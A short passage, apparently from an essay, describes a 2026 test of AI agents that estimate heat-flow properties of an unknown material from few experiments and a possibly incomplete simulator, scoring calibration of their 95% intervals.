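Researchers can measure some of what critics and proponents disagree about. Jack Clark describes a 2026 test in which an AI agent gets an unknown material, a simulator of how heat flows through it, the result of one heating experiment and the chance to design four more. The simulator may leave out real physics. The agent has to give 95% intervals for its answers, so the test can expose overconfidence as well as error. When physics was missing, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Repeating the test with three experiments, then two, one and none, would show how far better reasoning can make up for missing data, at least for a problem of this size.
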